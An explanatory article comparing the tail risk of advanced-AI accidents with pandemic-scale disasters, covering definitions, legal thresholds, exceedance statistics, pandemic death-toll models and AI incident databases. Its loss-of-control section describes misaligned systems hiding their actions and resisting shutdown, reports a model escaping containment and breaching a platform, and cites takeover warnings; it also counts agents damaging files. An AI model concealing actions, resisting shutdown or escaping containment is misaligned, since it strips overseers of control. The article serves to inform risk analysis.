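# Tail risks of accidents from advanced AI compared with pandemic-scale catastrophes

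## What is an AI accident, and how is a tail risk measured?

The tail risk of accidents from advanced AI is the small chance of very large unintended harm, in which a capable system acts against the wishes of its developers and users and thousands, millions or more people die. "Advanced AI" means general-purpose systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, mostly large language models and the agents that run on them. No AI accident so far has come close to the death toll of a major pandemic. Pandemics are still the usual yardstick because they are among the few events that have killed millions of people within a few years and left records.

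The best-known comparison of AI risk with pandemics is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organization, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported more than 300 signatories. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the public had paid no attention to pandemics before COVID-19, and he wanted institutions for AI in place before anything similar happened.

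The signatories were ranking priorities and gave no probability. The only outcome they named was extinction, which no pandemic on record has come close to causing. They didn't separate accidents from attacks, and later warnings often don't either. When Anthropic researchers acknowledged in September 2026 that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described two ways this could happen, people weaponizing AI and people losing control of it. That November, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned more specifically of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which is a claim about lost control alone.

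### Accidents, misuse and structure

An AI accident is harm from an AI system that neither its developer nor its user intended. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. This distinction was already common when *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described it. The paper's standard example of an accident is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. In 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a poison on the Tokyo subway without using AI. If a similar group got a chatbot's help in making the poison, that would be misuse, even if the chatbot worked exactly as its developer had designed it.

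Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that some harm comes from neither accidents nor misuse. If AI made missile submarines much easier to track, a government that feared losing its own would have a reason to strike early in a crisis. That could start a nuclear war even though no AI system had malfunctioned or been misused. They call this structural risk, in which technology leads to harm by changing the situation people are in.

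Competition can be among the causes of an accident. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that jerky braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident because nobody meant to kill anyone. Calling it an accident in this sense does not mean that nobody was to blame, since the term includes harm caused by negligence.

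Among the most severe AI accidents, loss of control matters most. It occurs when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to write, sets a slightly higher bar, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, along with everyday unreliability, rather than as malicious use, because no person chose the outcome. In the usual scenario the system is *misaligned*, meaning that it tends to act in ways that conflict with what its developers or users want. The goal they gave it may have been a poor stand-in for the one they had in mind, or training may have taught it the wrong general lesson. The system may then hide its actions or resist shutdown, which can look purposeful.

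Loss of control is not always an accident. If someone builds or instructs a system to escape control, out of malice or a belief that AI should be free, the harm is misuse. Societies could also hand over so many decisions to AI that people gradually lose control without any one system misbehaving. The report calls this passive loss of control, and it is closer to structural harm. An escape counts as loss of control only if people cannot stop the system afterwards. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). This smaller escape was an AI accident but not a loss of control.

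Definitions of an AI accident differ, which affects what a published risk estimate covers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses "accidental" for organizational failures like those behind Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle disaster, and puts rogue AI in a separate category. An estimate of accident risk in this sense would leave out the rogue AI scenarios that worry many people most.

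"Incident" is an even looser term. The AI Incident Database explains that in aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident only raises the chance of an accident, such as a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines an AI incident to include harm from the use of AI as well as from its failure, so a count based on that definition includes misuse.

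### A ladder of severity

Size causes as much confusion as intent, mostly because of the word "catastrophic". SB 53, California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers, sets a fairly low threshold for it. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act now has the same figures, according to the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). They came from an amendment that replaced the state's earlier wording with California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

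Both laws cover accidents and misuse together. The incident must involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is misuse in the typical case;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which could be misuse or an accident;
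- evading the control of its developer or user, which is normally an accident.

An event can qualify without any deaths. The Tokyo attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, so a repeat with a model's expert help would qualify on injuries alone. But the harm must come from a "single incident", so if a medical chatbot's mistakes killed a thousand patients in a thousand separate cases, the total would not count.

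The next threshold comes from a 2026 survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Its worst level of harm starts at more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, according to the University of Queensland (2026). The survey used that level for all 24 of its risks, deliberate or not. A COVID-scale event ranks above it, and a global catastrophe ranks highest. The main forecasting studies set the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10% of humanity dead within five years, a choice the researcher Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The shares below assume a world population of about 8.3 billion.

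| Rung | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" in California and New York law | More than 50 dead or seriously injured (or over $1 billion in property damage) | 0.0000006% |
| Worst level in the 2026 expert survey | More than 1 million (or the financial or political equivalents) | 0.012% |
| COVID-scale event | Millions to tens of millions within a few years | Roughly 0.02% to 1% |
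| Global catastrophe | About 830 million or more within five years | 10% |
| Extinction | About 8.3 billion | 100% |

The lowest level on the scale and a global catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 16 million, yet writers use "catastrophic" for both. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines the word as several million deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at around 10% of the global population and gives the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as a historical example. But the world population was then about 1.8 billion, so the 1918 pandemic killed only about 3% to 6% and falls short of that threshold. COVID-19 killed a smaller share still. A global catastrophe by this definition would therefore be worse than any pandemic of the past century, and a forecast of one cannot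 be compared directly with the chance of another COVID-19.

### Measuring a tail

AI accidents and pandemics come in all sizes, so a single probability for either means little. Analysts of rare disasters instead use the exceedance probability, which is the chance, usually per year, of an event *at least* as large as a given size. The return period gives the same information as the average time between such events, which is one divided by their yearly rate. For rare events, the yearly rate and the yearly chance are almost the same number.

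| Deaths, at least | Hazard A: chance per year | Hazard A: return period | Hazard B: chance per year | Hazard B: return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10 years | 10% | 10 years |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 3.2% | about 32 years |
| 100,000 | practically zero | – | 1% | 100 years |
| 1 million | practically zero | – | 0.32% | about 320 years |
| 10 million | practically zero | – | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

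The two hazards are indistinguishable in the top row. Further down, the chances for hazard A fall sharply, while those for hazard B fall slowly. This slow decline is called a heavy tail. Hazard B follows a power law, which means that each tenfold rise in size divides the chance by the same amount, here about 3.2 (the square root of ten). The chance of an event of size *x* or more is proportional to 1/*x*^α, where α is the tail exponent, here 0.5. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

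A return period of 100 years does not promise a century of peace after each event. To turn a yearly chance into a chance over a longer span, start with the probability of getting through unharmed. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of a year without the event is 1 − *p*, the chance of *n* such years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one event is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%. Over a century, it is about 63%. Adding up the yearly chances would give 50% for the 50-year period, which is too high because it double-counts histories in which the event happens twice.

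Forecasters often give one figure for a whole period, which the same formula can convert to a yearly chance. A 5% chance over 25 years is about 0.2% a year, if the chance is the same every year and no year affects the next. Those are large assumptions for AI, because AI systems change from month to month. If the chance varies, each year needs its own *p*, and the yearly chances of avoiding the event have to be multiplied together to get the chance of avoiding it over the whole period. Extinction can have a yearly chance, but a return period makes no sense for something that can happen only once.

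Heavy tails also pull the average far above the typical outcome. In nine years out of ten, each invented hazard produces no event with 1,000 or more deaths. When hazard B does produce one, the toll is under 10,000 about two times in three. Its average yearly deaths can be calculated by counting every event at the lowest figure for its row. Events of between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths have a yearly chance of 10% − 3.2% = 6.8% and contribute 68 deaths a year. The next three bands contribute 220, 680 and 2,200. Events of 10 million or more, at 0.1% a year, contribute 10,000. The total is about 13,000 deaths a year, three-quarters of it from events expected once in a thousand years. The same calculation for hazard A gives about 110.

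Extending the table to larger events would raise the average for hazard B further, because with a tail exponent of 1 or less, each tenfold step in size adds at least as much to the average as the step before. The average stops growing only if event size has a maximum, which for deaths is the world's population.

A record without large disasters is therefore hard to interpret. Hazard B has about an 85% chance (0.9968^50) of going 50 years without an event that kills a million people. Averaging the deaths over such a period would typically give 1,000 a year or fewer, when the true figure is at least 13,000.

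## How often do pandemics as large as COVID-19 occur, and how is that known?

Based on historical records and simulations, the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 is estimated at about 1% to 5%. Much of that range comes from differences in how COVID-19 deaths are counted, with totals running from 7 million to more than 20 million. The estimates cover natural outbreaks. A pandemic that someone started with an AI system's help would be misuse, and there are none in the historical record.

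### COVID-19 as a yardstick

Countries reported about 7.0 million deaths from COVID-19 between 2020 and 2023, but the true toll was much higher. *World health statistics 2026* (2026), the World Health Organization's yearly data report, gives 22.1 million excess deaths for the same four years, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. Excess deaths peaked at 10.4 million in 2021, when 17.9% more people died than expected, and fell to 3.3 million in 2023.

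Excess deaths include unrecorded deaths from the virus and deaths from other causes because hospitals were full. The count also subtracts deaths that the pandemic prevented, for instance through lighter traffic. The gap between excess and reported deaths depends mostly on the region. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues compared reported deaths for 2020 and 2021 with WHO's earlier estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths in those years. Excess deaths were 1.1 times reported deaths in the United States, 8.5 times in sub-Saharan Africa and 10 times in India. In China, excess deaths were slightly below zero because the country's controls had prevented more deaths than the virus had yet caused. Deaths there rose sharply only in December 2022, when the government gave up those controls. Madhav and colleagues estimate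 that the virus itself killed 11 to 12 million people worldwide in 2020 and 2021.

Other groups got higher totals. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research center at the University of Washington, estimated 18.2 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021. The Economist's statistical model, which covered a longer period, gave a range of about 19 million to 36 million. Each group has to estimate how many people would have died without the pandemic and how many died in countries that don't register deaths reliably. The gaps in the records are large, since only about 12 million of the 61 million people who died in 2023 had a meaningful cause of death on record with WHO.

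Reported COVID-19 deaths equal 0.09% of the 7.8 billion people alive in 2020, and WHO's estimate of excess deaths equals 0.28%. The 1918 influenza killed roughly 3% to 6% of the world's population, at least ten times the share that COVID-19 killed.

Estimates of the economic loss differ even more, because they measure different things. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected in 2022 that the pandemic would cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. In 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost to the United States alone at about $16 trillion, but only around half of that was lost output, and the rest was a money value for early deaths and damaged health. Even the IMF figure, which counts only lost output, is more than a hundred times the $100 billion threshold for the worst level of harm in the 2026 expert survey.

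### Four centuries of epidemics

A single pandemic can't show how often pandemics as large as COVID-19 occur, so Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled a record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped at 1945 to include only epidemics that had run their course without vaccines or effective drugs. They excluded diseases that are still active, such as HIV/AIDS, and merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease into one. Historical sources give death tolls for 182 of the epidemics, show only that fewer than 10,000 people died in each of another 108, and give no toll for the remaining 105.

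Marani and colleagues ranked the epidemics by *intensity*, which is the number of deaths divided by the length of the epidemic and by the world population when it began. This makes a plague in 1630 comparable with a modern pandemic. A disease that kills slowly over decades ranks low, even if its total death toll is high. For COVID-19, they used the 3.55 million deaths that countries had reported in its first 72 weeks, or about 2.5 million a year, which gives an intensity of 0.33 deaths per 1,000 people per year. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7, based on their preferred estimate of 32 million deaths.

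They then fitted a *generalized Pareto distribution* to the intensities. Statisticians often use this curve for extreme events, and a theorem supports the choice. If the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold settle into any stable pattern as the threshold rises, that pattern must be a generalized Pareto distribution (Chen and Wang, 2024, *Infinite-mean models in risk management*). The theorem doesn't guarantee that a few hundred epidemics are enough to reveal the pattern.

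In the version that Marani and colleagues used, the chance that an outbreak has intensity *i* or more is

H(*i*) = (1 − p₀) × (1 + ξ(*i* − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The formula has four fixed numbers:

- μ = 0.001 deaths per 1,000 people per year is the threshold above which the curve applies, equivalent today to about 8,000 deaths a year;
- p₀ = 0.62 is the share of outbreaks at or below that threshold (244 of the 395);
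- σ = 0.0113 sets the scale, in the same units as μ;
- ξ = 1.40 sets the heaviness of the tail.

At high intensities, the 1 inside the brackets is negligible, so the curve is close to a power law with a tail exponent of 1/ξ, or 0.71. Each tenfold increase in intensity then divides the probability of exceeding it by only about five. The curve fits the record over almost four orders of magnitude.

For COVID-19, *i* is 0.33, and subtracting μ leaves 0.329. Among outbreaks above the threshold, the share at least this intense is (1 + 1.40 × 0.329 / 0.0113)^(−1/1.40) = 0.0695. Since 0.38 of all outbreaks are above the threshold, the share of all outbreaks at least as intense as COVID-19 is 0.38 × 0.0695 = 0.026, or about one in 38.

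Converting this into a return period requires the number of outbreaks per year. Textbook extreme-value statistics assumes a constant rate, but in Marani and colleagues' record the yearly number varied ninefold, rising to 12 in the worst year, and years with many outbreaks tended to cluster. They therefore kept the intensity curve fixed and let the rate change from one 20-year window to the next. For a year with *n* outbreaks, the chance that none reaches intensity *i* is (1 − H(*i*))^*n*. Averaging this over the 20 years of a window and subtracting the result from 1 gives the yearly chance of at least one such epidemic.

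For 2000 to 2019, the method gives a return period of 59 years for COVID-19's intensity, which implies a rate of about 0.64 outbreaks a year (38 outbreaks divided by 59 years). The return periods for the other two events in the table imply similar rates, between 0.7 and 0.8.

| Event | Deaths per 1,000 people per year | Chance that an outbreak is at least this intense | Return period (95% interval) |
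|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as observed | 0.33 | 2.6% | 59 years (55–64) |
| COVID-19 without control measures | 2.63 | 0.61% | 209 years (182–244) |
| 1918 influenza | 5.7 | 0.35% | 400 years (332–489) |

Allowing the rate of outbreaks to vary over time changes the estimates considerably. Around 1918, when outbreaks were much more frequent than they are now, the return period for an epidemic like that year's influenza was 91 years. Assuming a constant rate gives 235 years for every period, which is too long for 1918 and too short for today. Some of the variation may come from changes in how carefully people recorded outbreaks, although Marani and colleagues expect this to affect mainly the early part of the record.

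Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic that kills at the rate COVID-19 actually did occurs about every 59 years, while a virus as dangerous as COVID-19 would have been without control measures appears about every 209 years. The second return period is longer because a return period counts all events of at least a given size, and fewer epidemics reach an intensity of 2.63 than reach 0.33. The higher intensity is based on modeling work which suggested that, in some countries, up to eight times as many people would have died without lockdowns, contact tracing or quarantine. Marani and colleagues multiplied the worldwide intensity by eight, which is at the high end. They had a sound reason to adjust it, since the epidemics in their record had met little effective medicine.

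Their best-known result is a 38% chance of experiencing an epidemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime. It assumes that such epidemics occur once every 209 years on average and that a lifetime is 100 years, which gives 1 − (1 − 1/209)^100. With an average interval of 59 years, the same formula gives 82%.

The narrow intervals in the table understate the uncertainty. They account for errors of up to 50% in either direction in each historical intensity, but not for the possibility that the curve itself is wrong. The estimate for today also combines the deadliness of epidemics before modern medicine with the number of outbreaks since 2000, and nobody knows how valid that combination is. The return period depends on the choice of death count as well. Replacing the early reported deaths with WHO's 22.1 million excess deaths, spread over four years, raises the intensity to about 0.7 and the return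 period to around 90 years.

The rate could also change. Other researchers have documented a large rise in new diseases between 1940 and 2000, caused partly by people moving further into animal habitats. Marani and colleagues calculated that if the outbreak rate tripled, the return period for a pandemic like the one in 1918 would drop from 400 years to 127.

### Simulated pandemics

Madhav and colleagues considered historical counts unreliable for events this rare, so they used the methods that insurers apply to hurricanes and earthquakes. Their computer model simulates how outbreaks of influenza, coronaviruses and a few other viruses start and spread through a world with realistic travel, health systems and countermeasures. They used it to simulate the next year 100,000 times. The share of simulated years in which pandemic deaths exceed a given number is the estimated annual probability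 of exceeding that number, called the exceedance probability.

| Deaths from a respiratory pandemic, at least | Chance per year | Chance over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.3% | 80% |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 66% |
| 25 million | 2.6% | 48% |
| 100 million | 0.6% | 14% |

Madhav and colleagues conclude that a pandemic with COVID-19's mortality has a yearly chance of 2% to 3%, or a return period of 33 to 50 years. They cite 6.5 million reported deaths in the same passage, but in their simulations even a toll of 8 million or more has a 4.5% yearly chance, and 2% to 3% corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 million deaths. Their estimate is therefore about right if COVID-19's mortality means WHO's excess deaths, but too low if it means reported deaths.

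Madhav and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound. Their model omits bacterial diseases, mosquito-borne infections, viruses not yet known to infect people, laboratory accidents and deliberate releases. But many of the model's inputs are uncertain, so the estimates could be well off in either direction, and the published confidence intervals reflect only random variation in the sample of simulated years.

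A cruder check is to count past pandemics without using a model. Since 1900, two pandemics, those of 1918 and 2020, have each killed at least 7 million people within a few years, a rate of about one every 60 years. If the threshold is a million deaths, the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 also count, and the average gap falls to about 30 years. Two or four events are weak evidence, but these rates are in the same range as those from the more elaborate methods.

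### An apparently infinite average

It is harder to estimate how large such a pandemic might become than how often one occurs. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) provides the most cited answer, based on 72 epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths each, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The paper uses total deaths instead of intensity. It does not estimate a yearly rate, so its results describe how many people an epidemic kills once it has started.

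The median epidemic on Cirillo and Taleb's list killed 76,000 people, while the average one killed 4.9 million. A handful of disasters account for most of the gap. The Black Death, at 137.5 million deaths on their central estimate, makes up nearly 40% of all deaths on the list. If epidemics had a stable average size, the largest one's share of deaths should shrink toward zero as the list grows. Cirillo and Taleb plotted this share as epidemics were added in chronological order and found no sign of it shrinking.

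They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and got ξ = 1.62. The tail exponent is the inverse, 0.62, which implies a slightly heavier tail than the 0.71 that Marani and colleagues found for intensity. With an exponent that low, the mathematical average is infinite unless something limits the size of events, so the average of the recorded death tolls tends to keep climbing as more epidemics enter the record.

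Real epidemics have a ceiling at world population, which Cirillo and Taleb built in by stretching the scale before fitting the curve. If *Y* is the number of deaths, *L* the smallest toll they considered and *H* the world population (7.7 billion in their paper), they replaced *Y* with

*Z* = *L* − *H* × ln((*H* − *Y*)/(*H* − *L*)).

This transformation barely changes the death tolls of recorded epidemics. The Black Death's toll goes from 137.5 million to 138.7 million. Tolls closer to the whole world population increase far more: the death of half of humanity becomes 5.3 billion, 90% becomes 17.7 billion, and everyone becomes infinity. A power law without a ceiling can legitimately describe *Z*, so they fitted the curve to *Z* and then converted the result back into actual deaths, where the average is finite.

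They call this average the *shadow mean*, because it includes disasters that are possible under the curve but have not yet happened. For epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths. The plain average of recorded epidemics above that size, the *sample tail mean*, is 13.9 million. By this estimate, the historical average understates the average death toll of a major epidemic by almost a third. When smaller epidemics are included, the shadow mean is 7 million deaths and the plain average is 4.9 million.

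Ancient death tolls are unreliable, so Cirillo and Taleb tested how much that mattered. They made 10,000 copies of the data in which each toll could be up to 20% too high or too low, and another 10,000 in which they deleted between one and seven epidemics at random. In both tests ξ stayed above 1. But the estimate of 1.62 had a standard error of 0.52, so it was only a little more than one standard error above 1, the value below which the average is finite. They acknowledged in a footnote that more data might bring ξ below 1, but argued that epidemic deaths would still be too erratic for sample averages to be very reliable.

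### Is it really a power law?

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, analyzed the same 72 epidemics and concluded that a power law was possible but that the data did not establish one. The main alternative was the *log-normal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. A log-normal tail can look much like a power law over a wide range, but its exponent gradually rises as events get larger, so the most extreme events are rarer than under a power law and the average is finite.

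The log-normal curve fitted all 72 epidemics well, but the power law was acceptable only for the 43 with more than about 33,000 deaths. Corral then formally tested whether the log-normal's extra parameter improved the fit enough to justify including it. It didn't for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 360,000 deaths, so the simpler power law was enough. With more epidemics included, the log-normal was significantly better.

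This result does not show that the largest epidemics follow a power law, because log-normal data can produce it too. Corral generated artificial epidemics from a log-normal curve and ran the same test on them. The power law again seemed sufficient for the largest events, on average the top 23. The artificial data also reproduced the other signs of an infinite average that Cirillo and Taleb had relied on, including the largest event's persistently large share of the total.

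Another problem is that if the tail were a true power law, the estimated exponent should level off when only larger epidemics are included. Corral's estimate kept rising, from 0.34 above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and more than 1 for the very largest epidemics. A log-normal tail would produce this rise. He also points out that a positive ξ from the common Hill estimator isn't evidence of a power law, since that method assumes one and can only return positive values.

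Corral also criticized the list itself. It contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but 11 since 2008. It also omits ten epidemics he named in Spain alone, each of which killed more than 10,000 people. Randomly deleting epidemics, as Cirillo and Taleb did, shows how sensitive the result is to a few missing entries, but it cannot correct for a record that systematically leaves out all but the worst disasters. However, Corral got similar results when he repeated the analysis for 1485 to 2000, which the list covers more evenly, so the gaps may not explain the shape of the curve.

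The simplest model of contagion gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law. In this model, an outbreak's course depends on the average number of people each patient infects. If the average is below 1, the outbreak dies out quickly, and if it is above 1, the outbreak either dies out by chance or spreads through the population. At exactly 1, outbreak sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5. Corral notes that societies may push epidemics toward this point, because people take precautions when deaths rise, which brings the average back down to around 1. He considers the model too simple to prove anything about real epidemics.

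Corral estimated how many deaths to expect from an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The simple historical average was 21 million, the log-normal curve gave 109 million, and the power law gave infinity. He accepts that a cautious risk manager might therefore prefer the power law, but regards this as separate from whether it is true.

Corral (2024) later examined the shadow mean in *Moments of undersampled distributions*. He kept the exponent of 0.62 and the minimum of 200,000 deaths, simplified the rest of the curve to a plain power law, and varied only how the tail ends near a world population of 8 billion.

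| How the tail ends | Average deaths, given at least 200,000 |
|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 26.5 million |
| All events above world population become "everyone dies" | 29.9 million |
| Power law stops abruptly at world population | 18.3 million |
| Gradual decline on a scale of 8 billion deaths | 16.3 million |
| Gradual decline on a scale of 80 million deaths | 2.7 million |
| Recorded epidemics | 14.0 million |

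Corral was surprised that Cirillo and Taleb's supposedly smooth ceiling gave a higher average than an abrupt cutoff. The average is higher because their method moves every hypothetical epidemic with more deaths than there are people to just below the ceiling, which makes the death of almost everyone more likely than the death of, say, two-thirds. Corral could see no physical reason for that. He also thinks world population is a poor ceiling because epidemics seldom reach everyone.

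The lowest figure in the table is also hard to believe. A tail that starts to fail at 80 million deaths fits badly with a record that includes the Black Death, and its average is a fifth of the historical one. The data barely help to choose among the more plausible endings, because most of the curves are practically identical up to a billion deaths, and a set of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including one that large. Corral concluded that calculating the average is pointless, because the result depends mainly on which ending the analyst chose.

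Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models in general, with Cirillo and Taleb's pandemics among their examples. They grant that real losses are always finite, but argue that such models often fit the available data better and that imposing a ceiling or a lighter tail can give unstable or misleading answers. Corral agrees with the last point and concludes that researchers should stop calculating averages, while Chen and Wang use it to argue for statistical methods that don't require a finite mean.

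### Beyond the largest pandemics on record

Some past pandemics may have killed more than a tenth of humanity. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the Plague of Justinian killed between 25 and 100 million people in 541 and 542, out of a world population of 213 million. The Black Death killed about 35% on the central estimate, but over 22 years, so it might not meet the five-year limit for a global catastrophe. Historians' figures for both are rough. Conditions have also changed since then, as doctors now have antibiotics and air travel can spread disease faster.

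According to Corral, the list shows that 1 in 72 epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths became as large as the Black Death. A count of past events can't give the probability of a larger one. Estimating that probability requires a curve that holds for sizes nobody has observed.

Extrapolating the formula from Marani and colleagues too far gives implausible results. At 0.7 outbreaks a year, the return period is roughly 1,000 years for an epidemic that kills 10% of humanity evenly over five years, and about 3,000 years if all the deaths come within one year. Those numbers are conceivable, but the formula also gives a return period of about 16,000 years for an epidemic intense enough to kill everyone on Earth in a single year, which is hard to reconcile with our species having survived for around 300,000 years. Outbreaks were surely rarer when people lived in small, scattered bands, but even so,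 the probability of the most intense epidemics must fall faster than the power law predicts. Marani and colleagues did not extend their curve this far.

The record of 395 epidemics is as compatible with a pure power law as with a truncated one, which falls off faster beyond some size. Critics of the pure power law say the truncated version fits better because the pure one predicts too many pandemics on the scale of 1918, but the evidence for this is thin. The pure power law predicts 1.4 epidemics at least as intense as the 1918 influenza, and there was one. It predicts about 0.3 that are ten times as intense, so even if it holds at every size, there was roughly a three-in-four chance of seeing none.

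In simulations by Madhav and colleagues, a respiratory pandemic with at least 110 million deaths has a yearly chance of 0.5%, and one with at least 220 million has a chance of 0.1%. Doubling the death toll therefore divides the chance by five, whereas a power law with an exponent of 0.71 would divide it by only 1.6. The steeper decline reflects the model's assumptions about biology and human behavior, which are weakest for the largest events. Madhav and colleagues note that a massive pandemic might provoke drastic measures that save many lives, or might cause a social collapse that kills many more people.

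Extending the simulated curve at the same slope, well past its last published point, gives a return period of nearly 20,000 years for a pandemic that kills 10% of humanity, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 years from the power law. For a natural pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, the historical and simulated estimates differ by a factor of about five at most, and much of that difference comes from how deaths are counted. The estimates for a global catastrophe differ by a factor of six to twenty, and another century of ordinary pandemics would do little to narrow that gap.

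## What harm have AI accidents done so far?

The deaths that lawsuits attribute to accidents with general-purpose AI models occurred one at a time, and the largest publicly claimed loss from such an accident is in the tens of millions of dollars. If older and simpler automation counts as AI, the worst death toll is 346. COVID-19 caused 22.1 million excess deaths. But advanced AI has been in wide use for only about four years, so its record is very weak evidence about the risk of rare, extreme accidents.

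### What the databases record

Most of what the public knows about AI accidents comes from news stories. The AI Incident Database's editors collect press reports, many of them sent in by volunteers, and merge all reports of the same event into one numbered entry. The numbering had passed 1,400 by March 2026 and had reached 1,697 by mid-September.

Most of these entries are not accidents. Of the five incidents at the top of the site that September, only one was an accident. An AI note-taking tool wrongly recorded that an Australian patient used psychedelic mushrooms. The other four were misuse. Two American police officers tracked women with a license-plate reader system, a Florida man allegedly made fake nude images of a former neighbor, and a man in Zürich reportedly used ChatGPT to help plan a knife attack on children.

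A larger sample gives a similar picture. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 109 incidents that the database added between February and April 2026. About half were scams, political fakes, sexual images made without consent, or cyberattacks, nearly all of them deliberate. Another 33 were in groups where accidents are common:

- 10 involved unreliable documents, such as court filings with invented citations;
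- 9 involved chatbots and self-harm, delusions or bad advice;
- 7 involved vehicles, robots or medical devices;
- 7 involved AI agents that damaged files or systems they were working on.

The remaining 22, mostly privacy and policing cases, are a mixture.

The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, covers the whole database and also finds that about half of the incidents were intentional. At most the other half were accidents, since some incidents may be classed as "other" rather than "unintentional". According to MIT, the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by an AI system's lack of capability or robustness fell. The number of accidents may not have fallen, though, because the total number of incidents was growing quickly.

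The tracker also scores the harm from each incident, on a scale where 1 means negligible and 4 or more means severe or catastrophic. A language model does the scoring in two steps, which *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes. The model first summarizes the news reports and lists the harms. In response to a separate request, it then gives a severity score for each category of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss or invasion of privacy. The second request leaves out the journalists' commentary, which had been distorting the results.

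The number of incidents with top scores is a poor measure of the tail. The scores aren't meant to be comparable across categories, so a 4 for privacy and a 4 for physical harm may represent very different levels of harm. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a score that differed from a human's by one or two points. Such errors matter most at the top of the scale, where true cases are rare. If 30 incidents in 1,000 deserved a 4 or 5, and the model wrongly gave one of those scores to 3% of the rest, almost half of the top group would be mistakes. At least one category is nearly empty. For an earlier version of the tracker, MIT's *Harm Severity* noted only one incident with more than negligible direct damage to the environment.

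Many incidents never reach the database because journalists cover only some of them and volunteers submit only some of that coverage, as Atherton told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. Reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, partly because press interest grew. Reporting is more complete in older industries. By one estimate, 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to American aviation authorities, according to Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

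These gaps matter less for tail risks, because the press is very unlikely to miss an AI accident that kills thousands of people in a week. It could easily miss harm spread thinly over many users, such as harm from bad medical advice, where each case looks like an ordinary illness. The database is therefore a poor guide to how often AI systems go wrong, but a fairly good guide to whether a sudden disaster has already happened.

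### The worst accidents

The deaths that people most often blame on general-purpose AI involve chatbots. Atherton's list includes a California teenager who died of an overdose in May 2025 after reportedly asking ChatGPT for advice about drugs, and a Colorado man whose suicide that November led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. Each case concerns one death, and it is hard to establish what would have happened without the chatbot.

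The deadliest accident in the database is probably the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control program responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. The crashes and the grounding that followed cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. The program followed fixed rules and was not trained on data, so many people would not call it AI.

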